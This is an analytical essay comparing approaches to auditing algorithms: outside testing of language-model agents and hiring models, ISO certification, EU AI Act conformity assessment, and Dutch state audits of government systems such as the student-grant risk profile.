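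Alexander and colleagues instead studied agents, language models that act on a person's behalf. For each demographic group, they generated 20 fictional people and had an agent play each one and choose between two reasonable actions. In 20 scenarios that offered a formal and an informal channel, such as booking a childcare place through an online portal or by text message, agents playing Native Americans and Pacific Islanders chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for agents playing white, Black and Asian people. An assistant that made the same assumptions about its users might steer some of them away from official channels without being asked.

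The study tested 804 combinations of an everyday activity and a trait (race, gender or politics), and found a statistically significant difference in 506. The researchers were looking for bias, so this result doesn't estimate how common it is. If a scenario showed no difference, they could have the model write a new one, up to three times. With four attempts at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about 150 findings among 804 combinations, which would be a substantial share of the 506 but not most of them.

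Language models are also hard to audit because they can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose every racial group in the study had the same 50% chance of choosing an action. With six groups of 20 agents, the highest and lowest group rates would still differ by about 28 percentage points on average. Alexander and colleagues therefore tested each gap against what chance would produce.

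The same problem affects résumé scores. Suppose scores for equally good résumés vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model marks one group of names down by 2 points on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% level, an auditor would need this many scores for each group:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 2² ≈ 392

An auditor who compared only 20 scores from each group would usually miss a difference between the groups. Running a single résumé 392 times would not help much either, because the result might hold only for that résumé. The auditor needs many different résumés and has to record the model version, the settings and the exact instructions. A model update can make the finding out of date within weeks.

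Sometimes an auditor has only a real ranking and cannot submit invented applicants. For these cases, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes removing the part of the ranking that the applicants' recorded qualifications explain, then testing whether group membership is associated with what remains.

### What outsiders cannot reach

Testing a language model alone leaves out the rest of the hiring process, such as the employer's cut-off score and a recruiter's second look. Depending on those steps, a two-point gap in scores might prevent hundreds of people from getting an interview, or it might affect nobody.

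Researchers can reply that matched applications can be sent to the employer instead of the model, so that the response reflects the cut-off, the recruiter and every other step in the process. This is a fair answer, and it gives them an advantage over an accountant who checks one control at a time. But researchers cannot tell from a rejection which step caused it, so they can establish that the process discriminates without being able to say what to repair.

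Researchers cannot test some systems this way. Nobody can lawfully send a benefits office 1,000 invented claims to see which ones its model flags. Two of the best-known findings of bias, in the reoffending score that ProPublica examined and in an algorithm that predicted patients' health costs, came from people who had obtained real case records. Outside testing suits systems that anyone can use, such as search engines, advertising platforms and commercial models, but it is weakest for government systems whose mistakes can leave people without an income.

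Accountants could also object that researchers choose their own criteria. This hardly mattered in the Facebook cases, because discrimination law supplied the test. But no law specifies how often an agent should book childcare through a portal. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 Americans which of the study's findings most deserved review, and some participants accepted differences that matched their own stereotypes. One objected that the agents made women seem too fearful of strangers, while another found the same behaviour realistic.

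Researchers who test systems from outside also face legal risk. In 2014, one of Sandvig's co-authors had recently received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against unauthorised computer access. Some scholarly associations also held that researchers must obey a website's terms of service, so a study that broke them could be impossible to publish. The criminal risk in the United States has since fallen. Sandvig and other researchers sued the government, and in 2020 a federal judge concluded that breaking a website's terms was not in itself a crime under the Act. In 2021, the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in a different case.

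A company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were collecting political adverts from volunteers' browsers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. Such a promise would help, but the auditee would still decide who counts as acting in good faith, and researchers test from outside to avoid that kind of control.

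Legislation gives researchers a firmer basis for access to data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they can study risks to society. A researcher could use it to study Facebook's job adverts, but not an employer's screening software or the benefits office's model.

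## The standard-setter's view: certify the system and its management

Outside researchers cannot access the benefits office's model, and an accountant would examine it only if the office asked. Standard-setters want to make examining such systems routine. They would write one standard for what a sound system and a well-run developer must do, have independent bodies check developers against it, and have another body supervise those bodies.

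The standard-setters' best argument is that common criteria make audit reports comparable. Suppose the benefits office wants to buy a model and six companies offer one, each with a favourable audit report. If six auditors used six sets of criteria, the office cannot tell whether the most favourable report went to the best company or came from the most lenient auditor. Verma and colleagues count the lack of standard audit tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI, along with developers' patchy documentation. A common standard helps with both, because developers know which records to keep before any auditor arrives.

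Even under a good standard, a lenient certifier could approve everyone and take business from stricter rivals. Standard-setters therefore see accreditation, the supervision of certifiers, as essential.

### From the standard to the certificate

ISO publishes standards but does not certify organisations. Certification bodies do, and most of them are private companies that charge the organisations they audit. An accreditation body oversees each accredited certifier by reading its files and watching its auditors at work, and can suspend its accreditation. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, and the UK has UKAS. Accreditation bodies also assess one another under international agreements, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate from another. The standards do not prevent unaccredited firms from selling certificates, so a buyer has to check who accredited the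 certifier.

Suppose the company that sold the benefits office its model wants a certificate. The certifier first reads the company's documents to see whether it is ready for an audit. Auditors then interview staff and compare the company's records with the standard. If they find a major nonconformity, a failure that casts doubt on the whole management system, the company must correct it before it can get the certificate. If the nonconformity is minor, the company only needs a credible plan to correct it. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

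The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and do a fuller audit before renewal. If the company has let its procedures lapse, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A researcher's published test has no such follow-up unless someone chooses to repeat it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

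In December 2023, ISO and its sister organisation IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management-system standard for AI. It applies to organisations that develop, supply or use AI, so both the software company and the benefits office could seek certification.

The organisation must decide which of its activities the management system covers, adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it. It must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them and carry out a separate impact assessment. It must also train staff, monitor results, conduct internal audits and correct failures, and its senior managers must review the management system regularly.

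An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing, event logs and dealings with suppliers. The organisation records which ones it uses in a "statement of applicability" and justifies any it leaves out.

An auditor checks whether these arrangements exist and whether people follow them. If the software company's rules require a new impact assessment before each major release, the auditor picks some releases and asks for their assessments. If the company says it tests its training data for gaps, the auditor asks to see the tests and what the staff did about the results.

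A shared standard makes the criteria comparable, but two auditors can still reach different findings. Suppose the company made 24 major releases in a year and skipped the impact assessment for two of them. The chance that an auditor who checks five releases at random will miss both is:

(19 × 18) ÷ (24 × 23) ≈ 0.62

If two certifiers each drew their own sample of five, there would be a 47% chance that only one of them would find the lapse. Accreditation can require competent auditors and sensible sampling, but findings will still depend partly on which items happen to be sampled.

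### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of the certifier

Certifiers of all management systems already follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. It forbids them to sell management-system consultancy, and a certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits must wait two years before certifying that client. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that work with ISO/IEC 42001. Their audit teams must understand AI as well as auditing, and the standard specifies how to calculate the time an audit needs. Without a rule on time, a certifier could undercut its rivals by doing shorter audits.

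These rules concern the auditor's skills and interests. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too narrow a view of independence where AI agents are involved. The auditee usually produces the logs and could have altered them, so an impartial auditor may still rely on bad evidence. Auditors also increasingly use AI tools, which may share a model with the system under audit and miss the same faults. Their formula for the number of independent opinions that *n* reviewers provide, if the reviewers' misses have correlation *ρ*, is:

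*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten AI reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. This warning matters less for the benefits model, because Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional audit is enough for a classifier that scores applications and leaves the decisions to a human.

### A certified company with an uncertified model

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy or maximum gap between groups. The software company could discover that its model flags 13% of foreign-born claimants whose claims are in order, record the risk, have a manager accept it and still keep its certificate. The auditor would object if the company had never checked for such errors or had ignored its own limit. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products or offices, which a buyer can check in its scope.

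Certifiers know that customers confuse a certified management system with a certified product. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids companies to put a management-system mark on a product or to use it in any way that suggests the product conforms. A salesperson who says "we are ISO certified" while demonstrating a model will still lead many buyers to think the model is certified.

Standard-setters could certify the product too. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue entry for a technical report on AI conformity assessment, describes how certifiers might apply ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The report also examines existing schemes for gaps, including in how to measure AI systems and assess their data. A certifier can test a helmet by hitting it with a known force, but before anyone can test a benefits model, someone has to choose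 which population to test, which error matters and what error rate is acceptable.

### Who assesses a high-risk system in Europe

The EU AI Act gives standards a legal role for what it calls high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, and would probably cover the benefits model. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product or organisation meets a legal or technical standard. In some cases, the provider must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity.

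The rules on who does what are in *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, and in the 2026 amendments.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider has fully applied the recognised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
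| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the law on that product specifies |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority assesses it instead of a notified body.

A company that sells software for choosing employees or borrowers, or for deciding which benefit claims to investigate, can assess the software itself. Verma and colleagues include hiring, education and welfare systems among those that notified bodies evaluate, but Article 43 leaves the assessment of these systems to their providers. Under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the system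 as documented. ISO calls this a first-party audit. The Act's preamble justifies limiting outside assessment, at least at first, partly by the present experience of certifiers. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the self-assessed uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

Where a notified body does take part, it examines much more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires it to assess both the quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system. It can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, demand further tests and, if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, run its own. It can examine the model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider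 must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

Both kinds of provider need a new assessment after a substantial modification. A system that continues to learn is exempt if the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them. For the benefits model, the exemption could cover scheduled retraining within stated limits.

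### What the presumption of conformity does

The Act describes its requirements in general terms, and the technical detail comes from harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to follow these standards, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that public authorities then have the burden of proving that the system does not comply.

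The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. For example, a provider that follows a standard on record-keeping gets no presumption that its model is accurate.

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, because its goals and definitions do not match the Act's. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company mostly pursues objectives it has set itself. The European replacement, EN 18286, covers the management system a provider needs to meet its legal duties. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the whole Act.

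CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard published in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, they adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

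That citation is an advance for the standard-setters, but it is easy to oversell. In July, before the citation, the British standards body BSI was already promoting EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". A quality-management standard can't provide that presumption for the whole Act, and even the presumption it does provide is open to argument. For high-risk systems, Article 40 refers to the section of the Act that sets requirements for the system itself, but the duty to have a quality management system is in the next section. The Commission's request for standards includes that duty, and the 2026 amendments mention a presumption for both sections, so the intention seems clear despite the unclear original wording.

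Standards for the other areas are further behind. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists the risk management standard as a draft open for comment in Germany until 11 November 2026. The delay matters most for biometrics, because a provider cannot choose self-assessment until there are recognised standards to apply.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moves that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in the products covered by Annex I to 2 August 2028. The regulation gives the late arrival of standards and of national authorities as reasons for the delay. In the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), Commission officials attribute the delays in standards largely to a shortage of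 technical experts.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same type and model under the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody alters them, and this would include the benefits office's existing model.

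A law that depends on standards has to wait for them, whereas discrimination law already covered Facebook's job adverts.

### Assurance without a certified system

Britain has chosen to focus first on the auditors themselves. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the government considered certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms, but thought the underlying standards were too immature. It planned instead to convene organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills an AI auditor needs, as steps towards professional certification or registration. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

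This could produce better auditors before Europe finishes its remaining standards. But two well-qualified auditors may still use different criteria, which is the problem standard-setters want to solve. Separate British guidance from 2026 on AI risks in the public sector recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team". As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it doesn't specify how independent they must be.

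The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For the benefits model, the office would assign responsibility, identify who might suffer from a wrongful flag, measure how often wrongful flags occur and decide what to do about them. NIST calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. There is no official certificate, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can use the framework as criteria, but a company can say it "follows NIST" without anyone having checked.

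### Who chooses the fairness threshold

The draft European standard prEN 18283 deals with managing bias in AI systems. Work on it began in August 2024, according to DIN's project page *Artificial Intelligence*, and the draft opened for comment in October 2026. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the draft covers bias in data and bias from design choices. It includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by what those two organisations have specified for the system.

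That phrase could give a provider a great deal of freedom. Suppose the software company had to choose a fairness test for the benefits model and write it into the specification. The figures from the worked example would give these results:

| Test in the specification | Native-born | Foreign-born | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of flags that prove right must be about equal | 40% | 40% | Pass |
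| The lower selection rate must be at least 0.8 of the higher | 92.5% | 80% | Pass (0.86) |
| The higher rate of wrongful flags must be at most double the lower | 4.7% | 13.3% | Fail (2.8 times) |

If the company changed "double" to "triple" in the last row, the same model would pass all three. An auditor could apply the standard correctly without asking whether triple was acceptable.

The abstract uses the word "includes", so the standard may also cover bias that the provider accepts but the law forbids. The Act itself gives little guidance on the threshold. *Standardised bias?*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, observes that Article 10, the Act's provision on data and bias, sets out principles but leaves much of the technical detail to the standards organisations. If they leave the threshold to the provider, nobody with public authority will have chosen it.

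Standard-setters reply that no single number would suit hiring, cancer screening and face recognition, because errors cause different harms in each. A procedural standard can still require the provider to choose a measure, justify it, test the system against it and keep the results. A company that allowed three times as many wrongful flags for foreign-born claimants as for others would have to record that in a file that an authority could demand to see. Discrimination law would still apply, since a presumption of conformity with the AI Act is no defence against a claim under a different law.

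This reply is convincing with regard to the authorities, because they can challenge a written threshold much more easily than an unstated one. It is less convincing with regard to claimants, who have no general right to read the technical file and may never learn that the company chose "triple".

### Questions of rights in a private committee

Critics also object to who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It argued that because harmonised standards have legal effect, the public should know whom the experts work for and be able to read the committee's minutes. The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman that standard-setting is a "private, independently operating activity" and that its own officials observe and advise but do not draft. When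 the group had earlier asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it held no documents showing them.

Pressure to finish may have made participation harder. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the standards organisations decided to let small groups of already active experts complete delayed drafts. The organisations also decided to let a draft skip its final formal vote if the vote held during the public comment period was favourable. A trade union or civil rights group that joined late would have fewer chances to change the text.

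The standard-setters can point to several safeguards. Countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment on EN 18286, and Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that could also comment. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed from the beginning. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object formally, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation.

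These safeguards go well beyond any that apply when a private auditor writes its own criteria, but they work better for checking that a standard matches the Act than for settling a question the Act left open. The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements, and a committee could easily treat the choice between "double" and "triple" as technical. Article 41 of the Act does allow the Commission to issue common specifications under certain conditions. The Commission could use them to set a fairness measure for benefits or hiring, and would then have to defend the number in public.

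## The public auditor's view: examine government algorithms on behalf of parliament

A supreme audit institution, a state's independent audit office, examines government and reports to parliament. Unlike a standards committee, it usually has a legal right to see the records it needs, such as a benefits office's case files. Its supporters think it is the right auditor for the algorithms that people can least avoid. For example, benefits claimants cannot switch to another benefits office the way a borrower who distrusts one bank's scoring can try another bank.

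A state auditor does not depend on the bodies it audits for work, as an accountant or a certifier does, so it loses no fees by publishing a harsh report. It can also read real case files, which most outside researchers cannot. It chooses which systems to examine, sets the questions and publishes the answers. Its report goes to members of parliament, who can summon the minister responsible.

State auditors also examine whether public spending achieves its purpose, so they can ask whether the office should be running the model at all, which a bias test or a certificate would not determine.

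### From accounts to algorithms

Audit offices developed their standards without AI in mind (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025, *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*). Norway's audit office led an early attempt to fill the gap. With data scientists from its counterparts in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, it wrote *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a white paper with a catalogue of questions for auditors. In *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Germany's Bundesrechnungshof calls the joint paper the first internationally agreed white paper of its kind and says the five offices drew on pilot audits as well as research. The offices warn that developers tend to optimise a numerical score and may neglect fairness and legal compliance.

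The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an accountability framework, *Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2021. It describes 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, it gives auditors questions to ask and procedures to carry out. The Netherlands Court of Audit published the Dutch framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021).

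| | What the auditor requests | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* | Project records, training data, code, performance logs | Whether the model's results can be reproduced, whether it performs as well in use as in development, whether errors differ between groups |
| GAO | Goals, staff roles, data sources, performance measures, monitoring plans | Whether the data are reliable and representative, whether results serve the programme's goals, whether performance drifts over time |
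| Netherlands Court of Audit | Stated purpose, risk assessments, supplier contracts, privacy assessments, access lists | Whether inputs match outputs, whether data or model create bias, whether staff who leave lose access |

The white paper is about machine learning, while the Dutch framework also covers simple rules written by hand, which can stop someone's pension just as a complicated model can. Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, cites both in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, so an office that starts later need not invent its own questions.

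Brand and colleagues find the Dutch framework very detailed but incomplete. It does not deal with human rights in general, and they would examine bias separately instead of under "model and data".

### Nine Dutch algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) applied its framework to nine algorithms at nine public bodies. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report, explains how the Court chose them. Each had to be in current use and have a large effect on people or businesses. The Court looked for algorithms that it thought agencies were most likely to be using badly, and for a mix of policy areas and techniques. Because it favored likely problem cases, its results are not an estimate for the government as a whole.

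The auditors asked each agency to explain how it limited each risk in the framework and to supply documents as evidence, and they interviewed staff. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the agency could respond before the team settled the ratings. If a safeguard was ineffective, the remaining risk was high unless the context or another measure reduced it. For example, if the benefits office could not say who could change its threshold, the auditors would first rate the risk as high, but might lower that rating if every change sent an alert to the head of claims. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the important points.

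Three of the nine met the requirements.

| Public body | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches number plates to addresses for traffic fines | Met |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Compares records and alerts municipalities to possible problems with welfare payments | Met |
| Driver testing office (CBR) | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Met |
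| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores the risk of applications for COVID-19 business support | Not met, mainly IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helps decide applications for housing benefit | Not met, mainly IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps decide state pension applications | Not met, mainly IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Not met on several points |
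| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Not met on several points |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Not met on several points |

The most common fault was that agencies did not know whether only authorised staff could access or change the data and the algorithm. This was true of six agencies. The Court had been reporting weak IT controls in government for years. An unauthorised change to the housing-benefit rules would still be serious, because the system that contains them calculates €15.8 billion a year in various benefits for 5.7 million households.

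The passport-photo case shows how an agency can lose control of a decision it is still responsible for. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the algorithm under a contract that did not clearly specify how the software should work. The office did not know which features of a photograph the software used, so it could not check whether the software rejected photographs of some groups more often. The Court had legal access to the agency but could not see those features either, because the agency did not have the information.

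Otherwise, the Court reported that algorithms were seldom a black box to its auditors, who saw the models and could explain in outline how they worked. Only two of the nine, the police and passport-photo systems, were technically complex, and neither made decisions on its own. The four that decided some cases automatically all used fairly simple rules or risk scores. These nine systems were therefore an easier test of the Court's method than a large machine-learning model would be.

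The Court reported that it could not rule out bias, because most of the agencies had never checked for it. The auditors judged safeguards from documents and interviews and did not compare outcomes between groups. At the benefits office, the same kind of audit would reveal that nobody had compared wrongful flags for native-born and foreign-born claimants, but it would not produce the 5% and 13% figures.

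Passing the audit also showed little about an algorithm's accuracy. One of the three algorithms that passed produced the Benefits Intelligence Agency's alerts to municipalities. In October 2022, five months after the report, the government told MPs that it had no figures on how often municipalities acted on these alerts or on whether the alerts were correct (Tweede Kamer [lower house], *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022). The ministry responsible had since asked the agency for better information, partly because of the audit.

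### What the agencies did next

The state secretary for digitisation asked the departments' information and privacy officers whether the agencies could responsibly keep using the six algorithms while fixing the faults, and their answers satisfied her. She responded quickly, but she was in effect asking insiders for a second opinion on an independent auditor's findings.

Some agencies did not accept the findings at all. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" and urged the responsible minister to step in.

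The justice ministry defended both. It said the police had already begun to look for further measures, and that the Court had rated 23 of their safeguards as fully effective. According to the ministry, most of the others existed but the police had not documented them well enough. This is a reasonable complaint about the published chart, which led MPs to believe that the police system met none of the requirements. Accountants can issue a qualified conclusion in a case like this. But safeguards without records are hard for outsiders to verify, and the bias check was missing, not just undocumented.

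For the migration directorate, the ministry questioned why a simple search tool should count as high-risk and how it could be biased, since it returns only a percentage showing how well two records match and officials decide whether they concern the same person. This dismisses the risk too quickly, because a name search could easily make more mistakes with names that have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and only a test would show whether it does. The ministry did agree to carry out an impact analysis.

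The police kept their forecasting system for some years more. It dated from 2014 and used crime reports to predict where burglary, street robbery and other offences were likely. In February 2026, the newspaper *NRC* revealed that the police had quietly dropped it. The justice minister explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026) that the police had begun to tighten their oversight of algorithms about a year and a half earlier. They found that the system no longer met current standards and that repairing it would cost more than it was worth. Its exact operational value had been unclear.

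The minister did not mention the Court's audit. The audit may have contributed to the stricter oversight, but the agency does not appear to have acted quickly, since at least two years passed between the report and the decision to stop.

### Police cameras on the motorway

In May 2026, the Court published an audit of another police system, iTrechter. Cameras read the number plates of passing vehicles, and the software looks for patterns that match a profile of criminal behaviour. A match produces a "hit", and officers decide whether to follow it up. The Court examined how a team that works on motorways and other main routes uses the system. The findings are in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the Algemene Rekenkamer's annual audit of the justice ministry.

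The auditors used the 2021 framework to check 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for longer than a year. The team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them and corrects mistakes quickly. The police did better than in 2022, although the two results concern different systems.

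The faults were still considerable. The police had not done the privacy assessment that the law requires for large-scale processing of this kind. For some profiles, they had not properly explained why they needed the data. Their procedure did not cover indirect discrimination, and they could not fully show that the IT systems were secure. The software was so old that it might fail beyond repair, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years.

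The Court also found that the police did not track how many hits on the motorway team's profiles officers followed up, or how many of those produced a result. Without these records, neither the police nor an auditor can work out how often the system flags innocent drivers, or whether this happens to some groups more than others. Four years earlier, the Court had told the government to check continuously for bias.

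### Student grants and the missing attribute

A different kind of Dutch audit did produce such numbers. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and from 2012 the education agency DUO used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. The profile gave higher scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. Inspectors could visit students' homes, and those whom DUO judged to be cheating had to repay money and pay a fine.

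The profile did not use ethnicity or nationality. In June 2023, however, journalists reported that students accused of fraud came overwhelmingly from families with a migration background, and the minister suspended the profile. DUO then gave data to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, for an independent examination. Because DUO did not record students' migration background, the auditors had to look for unequal treatment of a group they could not identify in the data.

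An auditor can use software to look for groups that the system treats differently. Floris Holstege and colleagues describe this method in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (2025), which covers more than 250,000 students. The auditor first chooses an outcome to compare, such as whether the profile rated a student as high-risk. The software then splits the students into clusters with similar characteristics. It keeps splitting where this reveals a cluster whose outcomes differ more from everyone else's, and stops before the clusters become too small. The auditor then looks at who is in the cluster with the worst outcomes.

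The software has gone looking for large gaps, so it will find some by chance. If an auditor tests ten clusters at the usual 5% threshold, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Holstege and colleagues therefore recommend finding the clusters in one part of the data and testing them on another. The auditor also has to use a stricter threshold when testing many clusters.

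A cluster of vocational students who live near their parents does not by itself show discrimination. To link the cluster to migration background, the auditors needed figures from Statistics Netherlands, which could report group totals without identifying individual students. To see how the clusters and group totals can be combined, suppose there are 1,000 students, and a profile rates 40% of those in one cluster as high-risk but 10% of the rest.

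| | Students | Of whom non-European background | Rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 200 | 100 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 100 | 10% |

If background makes no further difference within either row, the profile rates 50 of the 200 students with a non-European background as high-risk (40 + 10), or 25%. It rates 110 of the other 800 students as high-risk (40 + 70), or about 14%. Students with a non-European background are therefore rated high-risk almost twice as often, even though the profile never used migration background.

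The real audit found a disparity of this kind between students with a non-European migration background and students of Dutch origin. Clustering alone could not have established it. A cluster built from the same characteristics as a score partly reproduces the score's rules, so auditors need the national statistics to see whom those rules affect. Clustering may also miss a disadvantaged group whose members are scattered across many clusters. It is most useful for deciding where to look when nobody holds data on the protected attribute, and people must still judge whether there is a good reason for the gap.

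The government apologised in March 2024, and in November it announced that more than 10,000 students would get their money back, at a cost of about €61 million. It accepted that DUO had used evidence obtained through discriminatory selection. The case for repayment depended on showing whom the profile had singled out, which an audit of access rights and paperwork could not have shown.

### Three audits a year

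The student-grant profile is also an awkward case for supporters of state auditors. It had been running for ten years when the Court picked its nine algorithms. The Court selected for risk and impact on the public but did not include the profile, and journalists had to bring the problem to light.

The Court examines very few systems. Szabó (2025), the state secretary at the time, told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* that it was examining three algorithms that year, as in previous years. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* lists 433 AI systems that 70 public organisations were using or had used. If the Court chose three of these at random each year, without repeats, each system would have a 7% chance of being audited within a decade.

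The Court can reply that it chooses audits by risk and that a few audits can influence agencies it never visits. There is some evidence of this influence. In 2022 the government named the Court's framework as an important guide for the tax authority and the benefits department in their work on algorithms. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by two of the Court's auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, reports that the audits led organisations to make "significant leaps" in documenting how they process data. The auditors are describing the effect of their own work, but later auditors can verify whether documentation has improved.

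More audits would require more people with unusual skills. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen describe teams that combine knowledge of governance, privacy, data and IT, because no single specialist covers all of these areas. Auditors who want to rerun a model must also be able to read its code, and audit offices compete with technology companies for people who can. Shared guidance makes an audit easier to design, but someone still has to carry it out. Britain's National Audit Office reports in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not finding many machine-learning models in public decision-making. Where that remains true, a small team may be enough for now, although auditors also miss systems that nobody tells them about. In 2022 the Dutch government did not know how many of its algorithms made automated decisions.

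The delay is harder to defend, because the Court's annual audit covers a year that has ended and agencies may take years to act on its advice. Agencies can check their own algorithms faster, so the Court wants them to do so routinely. A state auditor can then test whether those checks work, much as an accountant tests controls.

An audit office also cannot order a ministry to switch off an algorithm. The Court can formally record a shortcoming against a minister and return to it the next year, and MPs can demand an explanation. After the 2022 report, MPs sent the government more than 25 written questions, and the answers revealed much that the audit had not. But this pressure depends on MPs staying interested, and a critical report is less of a threat to a minister with a comfortable majority than losing a certificate is to a company.

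Switching off an algorithm can also cause delays and errors, which state auditors are well placed to weigh against the harm from the algorithm itself. The government estimated that without the risk model for COVID-19 support, it would have needed about 252,000 extra hours of specialist work to pay businesses as quickly. The Court noted that the benefits department needed more staff to check applications after it stopped using an earlier risk model, which had used nationality and became part of the childcare-benefits affair.

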